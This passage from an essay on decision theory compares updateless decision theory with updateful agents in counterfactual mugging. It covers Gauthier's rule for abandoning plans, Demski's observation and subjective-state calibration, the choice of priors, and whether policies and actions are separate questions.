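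The rule treats a single old coin differently from a new coin each week. Suppose Omega will toss a new coin in each of 100 weeks, with stakes of $100 and $10,000, and the first lands heads. Your plan has cost you $100, but you expect another 99 × $4,950 = $490,050 from it, so you keep to it. If a single toss instead settles all 100 weeks, heads means the plan can only lose money, so you drop it at once. This fits the intuition behind Demski's weekly mugging, but you also refuse to pay even once, which most supporters of UDT consider a mistake.

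These results depend on what counts as one plan. If you treat each week as a separate plan, you refuse whenever a new coin lands heads. Nash bargaining has the same weakness because its result depends on which decisions the hypotheses bargain over together. If everyone knows that you follow Gauthier's rule, you can benefit only from plans that you would still keep after each observation that matters. A Nash bargain imposes much the same condition if each observation is a separate hypothesis and the fallback is to have no plan, which helps explain why the two approaches share this weakness.

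The case for Gauthier's rule is that people make plans to do better than they would without them, so a plan that has clearly failed to help has lost its purpose. A resolute chooser can reply that the plan served its purpose because it was a good bet when she made it, and that someone who loses an ordinary bet still owes the money. The two sides disagree about whether to measure a plan's benefit before or after finding out how lucky you were, which is the original dispute about counterfactual mugging.

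Gauthier's rule fails the test of self-endorsement, because an agent that follows it would pay almost $45 before the toss to become resolute. Pettigrew (2023) uses a closely related standard, calling a decision theory self-recommending if it permits its own use when applied to the choice between decision theories. The commenter under Soto's post had been trying to extend this work to plans, and suspected that sophisticated choice undermines itself. Whether resolute choice does better may depend on the version.

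### Putting a decision procedure into a problem

Another approach is to run each design through many problems and compare their average performance. In the essay that divides worlds by what an agent cares about, Demski explains what this would involve. Philosophers often describe a decision problem by the agent's beliefs and available actions at one moment. Demski calls this a decision-point. He defines a decision problem as a process that takes a whole decision procedure as input and produces a world, possibly with some randomness. The process can query what the procedure would do at various decision-points, as Omega does when it makes a prediction, but it cannot read the procedure's source code.

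We can then ask whether an agent could ever face the problem as described. In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene tends to cause both. Philosophers usually say that CDT recommends smoking to people who enjoy it. Suppose everyone follows CDT and knows it. They all smoke, with or without the gene, so smoking is no longer a sign of cancer. An agent that knows how it decides must therefore doubt the statistics, or doubt that they apply to it, so it can't consistently face the original problem.

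Demski's remedy is calibration, which requires the beliefs given in a problem to match what actually happens when the agent faces it. He defines two versions:

- **Observation calibration:** whenever the process consults the agent about an observation, the agent's beliefs must be correct for the worlds in which that observation is true. If the observation never occurs, there is no restriction.
- **Subjective-state calibration:** the agent's beliefs must be correct across all the occasions on which the process consults an agent with those beliefs, including the occasions when a predictor only imagines it.

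In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees heads is certain, under observation calibration, that the coin landed heads. This belief is correct in every world where it did, and it doesn't matter that Omega also consults an agent with the same belief after tails. An updateful agent refuses to pay and averages $0, while UDT averages $45.

Under subjective-state calibration, Omega must not fool the agent it imagines, so the agent can know only that it seems to see heads. It has this experience once in each run, as a real agent after heads and as an imaginary one after tails, so it must give each possibility a probability of one half. Paying costs it $10 if it is real and earns the real agent $100 if it is imaginary. An agent that cares about the real agent's money therefore expects a gain of $45 from paying, even if it updates on everything it knows.

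| Calibration | Updateful agent | UDT with the right prior |
|---|---|---|
| By observation | Refuses, $0 | Pays, $45 |
| By subjective state | Pays, $45 | Pays, $45 |

The first version favours UDT because it allows predictors to consider what the agent would do after a false observation. The second favours updating because it gives the agent the information it needs to do well without ignoring any of its observations. This second version is the formal counterpart of paying Omega because you might be in its simulation.

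A drawback of subjective-state calibration is that it requires a theory of how to assign probabilities to being one observer rather than another. If Omega imagined the agent twice after tails, the agent's chance of being real would be one half counting runs and one third counting agents. Omega could also change what the agent ought to believe just by imagining it, even if Omega ignored the imagined agent's answer. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* adds that Omega might use only a rough simulation, which could behave differently from the original. Omega might also simulate an agent that wants staplers in order to predict one that wants paperclips. Paying would then do nothing to get the simulated agent what it wants, a problem that mainly affects CDT.

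Demski thinks observation calibration is probably more general. Nearly every problem of the second kind can be reinterpreted as one of the first kind by adding possibilities, while the reverse seems to require limits on what predictors can do. He says he could be persuaded that the two are equally general, in which case this argument for UDT over updating would no longer hold.

### Where UDT gets its prior

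Even under observation calibration, a UDT agent has to supply its own prior, because the problem specifies only the agent's current beliefs at each decision point.

Suppose an agent in a counterfactual mugging sees heads, and its beliefs then record only that the coin landed heads and how Omega pays. The coin could have been fair, or it could have had a 95% chance of landing heads. The agent's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the expected value of paying, calculated before the flip, is $45 in the first and 0.95 × (−$10) + 0.05 × $100 = −$4.50 in the second.

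| Agent | Average with a fair coin | Average with a 95% coin |
|---|---|---|
| UDT, prior gives heads 50% | $45.00 | −$4.50 |
| UDT, prior gives heads 95% | $0 | $0 |
| Updateful | $0 | $0 |

For each of the two problems, there is a prior that makes UDT do as well as possible, but no single prior does this for both. With the wrong prior, UDT can do worse than updating. In the burning building, a more extreme example, calibration ensures that an updateful agent correctly believes there are no lizards around, so it leaves, while a UDT agent may still act on a prior that includes lizards.

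A partially updateless agent uses its current beliefs for some facts and its prior for others. By one standard, it should use its prior where it has good reason to trust that prior and a predictor may exploit an update, as with a coin from a long series of fair tosses. It should use its current beliefs where its prior was little more than a guess. This standard favours an agent that updates on being on Earth but not on how the coin landed. It isn't a formal rule, because the designer still has to judge which parts of the prior deserve trust.

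Demski suggests including the prior in the information the agent receives at each decision-point, alongside its current beliefs. The prior could then change from one decision-point to another, which would give a form of open-minded updatelessness. This would help when agents acquire new concepts, but the problem would have to specify how the prior should change.

Calibration is an idealisation. David Lewis, who helped develop CDT, thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and may not know their own motives. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build in such ignorance. He accepts that agents can be badly mistaken about the world, and that updating doesn't always correct their mistakes. He would give up calibration only in exchange for guarantees about learning, such as those Eventual Learning is meant to provide.

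### Are policies and actions separate questions?

Some philosophers think this comparison confuses two subjects. MacAskill holds that defecting can be the right action in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Demski attributes a similar view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations. On this view, UDT finds the best policy and EDT finds the best action, so the two theories don't conflict. The researcher Cole Wyeth would divide the subject into separate theories of actions, policies and agents.

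*On Functional Decision Theory* describes it as standard lore that people are sometimes better off being irrational. In its example, Donald would be better off if Stormy, who is considering blackmailing him, knew that he would irrationally expose her. If irrationality can be an advantage in this way, a partially updateless agent's higher average earnings don't show that paying is rational.

Demski's first reply takes the standpoint of a designer, who has to judge a decision procedure by how well it does in the problems it will face. If we agree to compare average results under observation calibration, UDT with the right prior is better in counterfactual mugging, and there is no second question on which EDT wins. But the reply depends on that agreement, and a person who has already seen heads and wants advice about what to do now may not care how well other procedures do on average.

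His other reply is that an agent's decisions should share a common purpose. An EDT agent would pay to restrict its later self, and its later self would pay to escape the restriction. Advice that supports both payments doesn't treat the two selves as parts of one agent. One test for such conflict is whether some other way of deciding would be better by the agent's preferences at some decision-points and worse by its preferences at none.

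This reply is stronger because it doesn't assume that average results are what matter. It still allows an agent to refuse Omega if the agent's uncertainty about what it values includes which way the coin landed. The reply therefore works against someone who cares equally about heads and tails and thinks it is good to be a person who pays, but still calls paying irrational.

The dispute affects design less than it seems to. Before the toss, MacAskill can agree that a designer should build an agent that pays, while holding that the agent will sometimes act irrationally. He and Demski would then build the same agent for the mugging but describe it differently. The dispute matters most to someone who has already seen heads and has made no commitment.

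### Is there an objective measure?

Soto wrote in 2024 that no objective measure exists for comparing decision theories. Demski's framework partly addresses this problem. Once we specify a set of problems, their probabilities and a kind of calibration, we can calculate how well each design does. In the mugging with evidence, an agent that updates only on the demonstration flips earns more in both versions than one that updates only on the official flip, so it does better whatever weights we give the two versions.

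Soto is still right that the choice of problems and weights is not objective. A fully updateless agent does at least as well as both of these agents in the mugging with evidence, so it looks like the best of the three. If we add Lizard World, the fully updateless agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth, where an agent that updates only on being on Earth would pay. Refusing costs an average of $45 if the agent is always on Earth, but earns $100 from the lizards whenever it is not. To say which agent is better, we need to know how often agents face the lizards, and the two agents differ in whether they use what they have learned about that.
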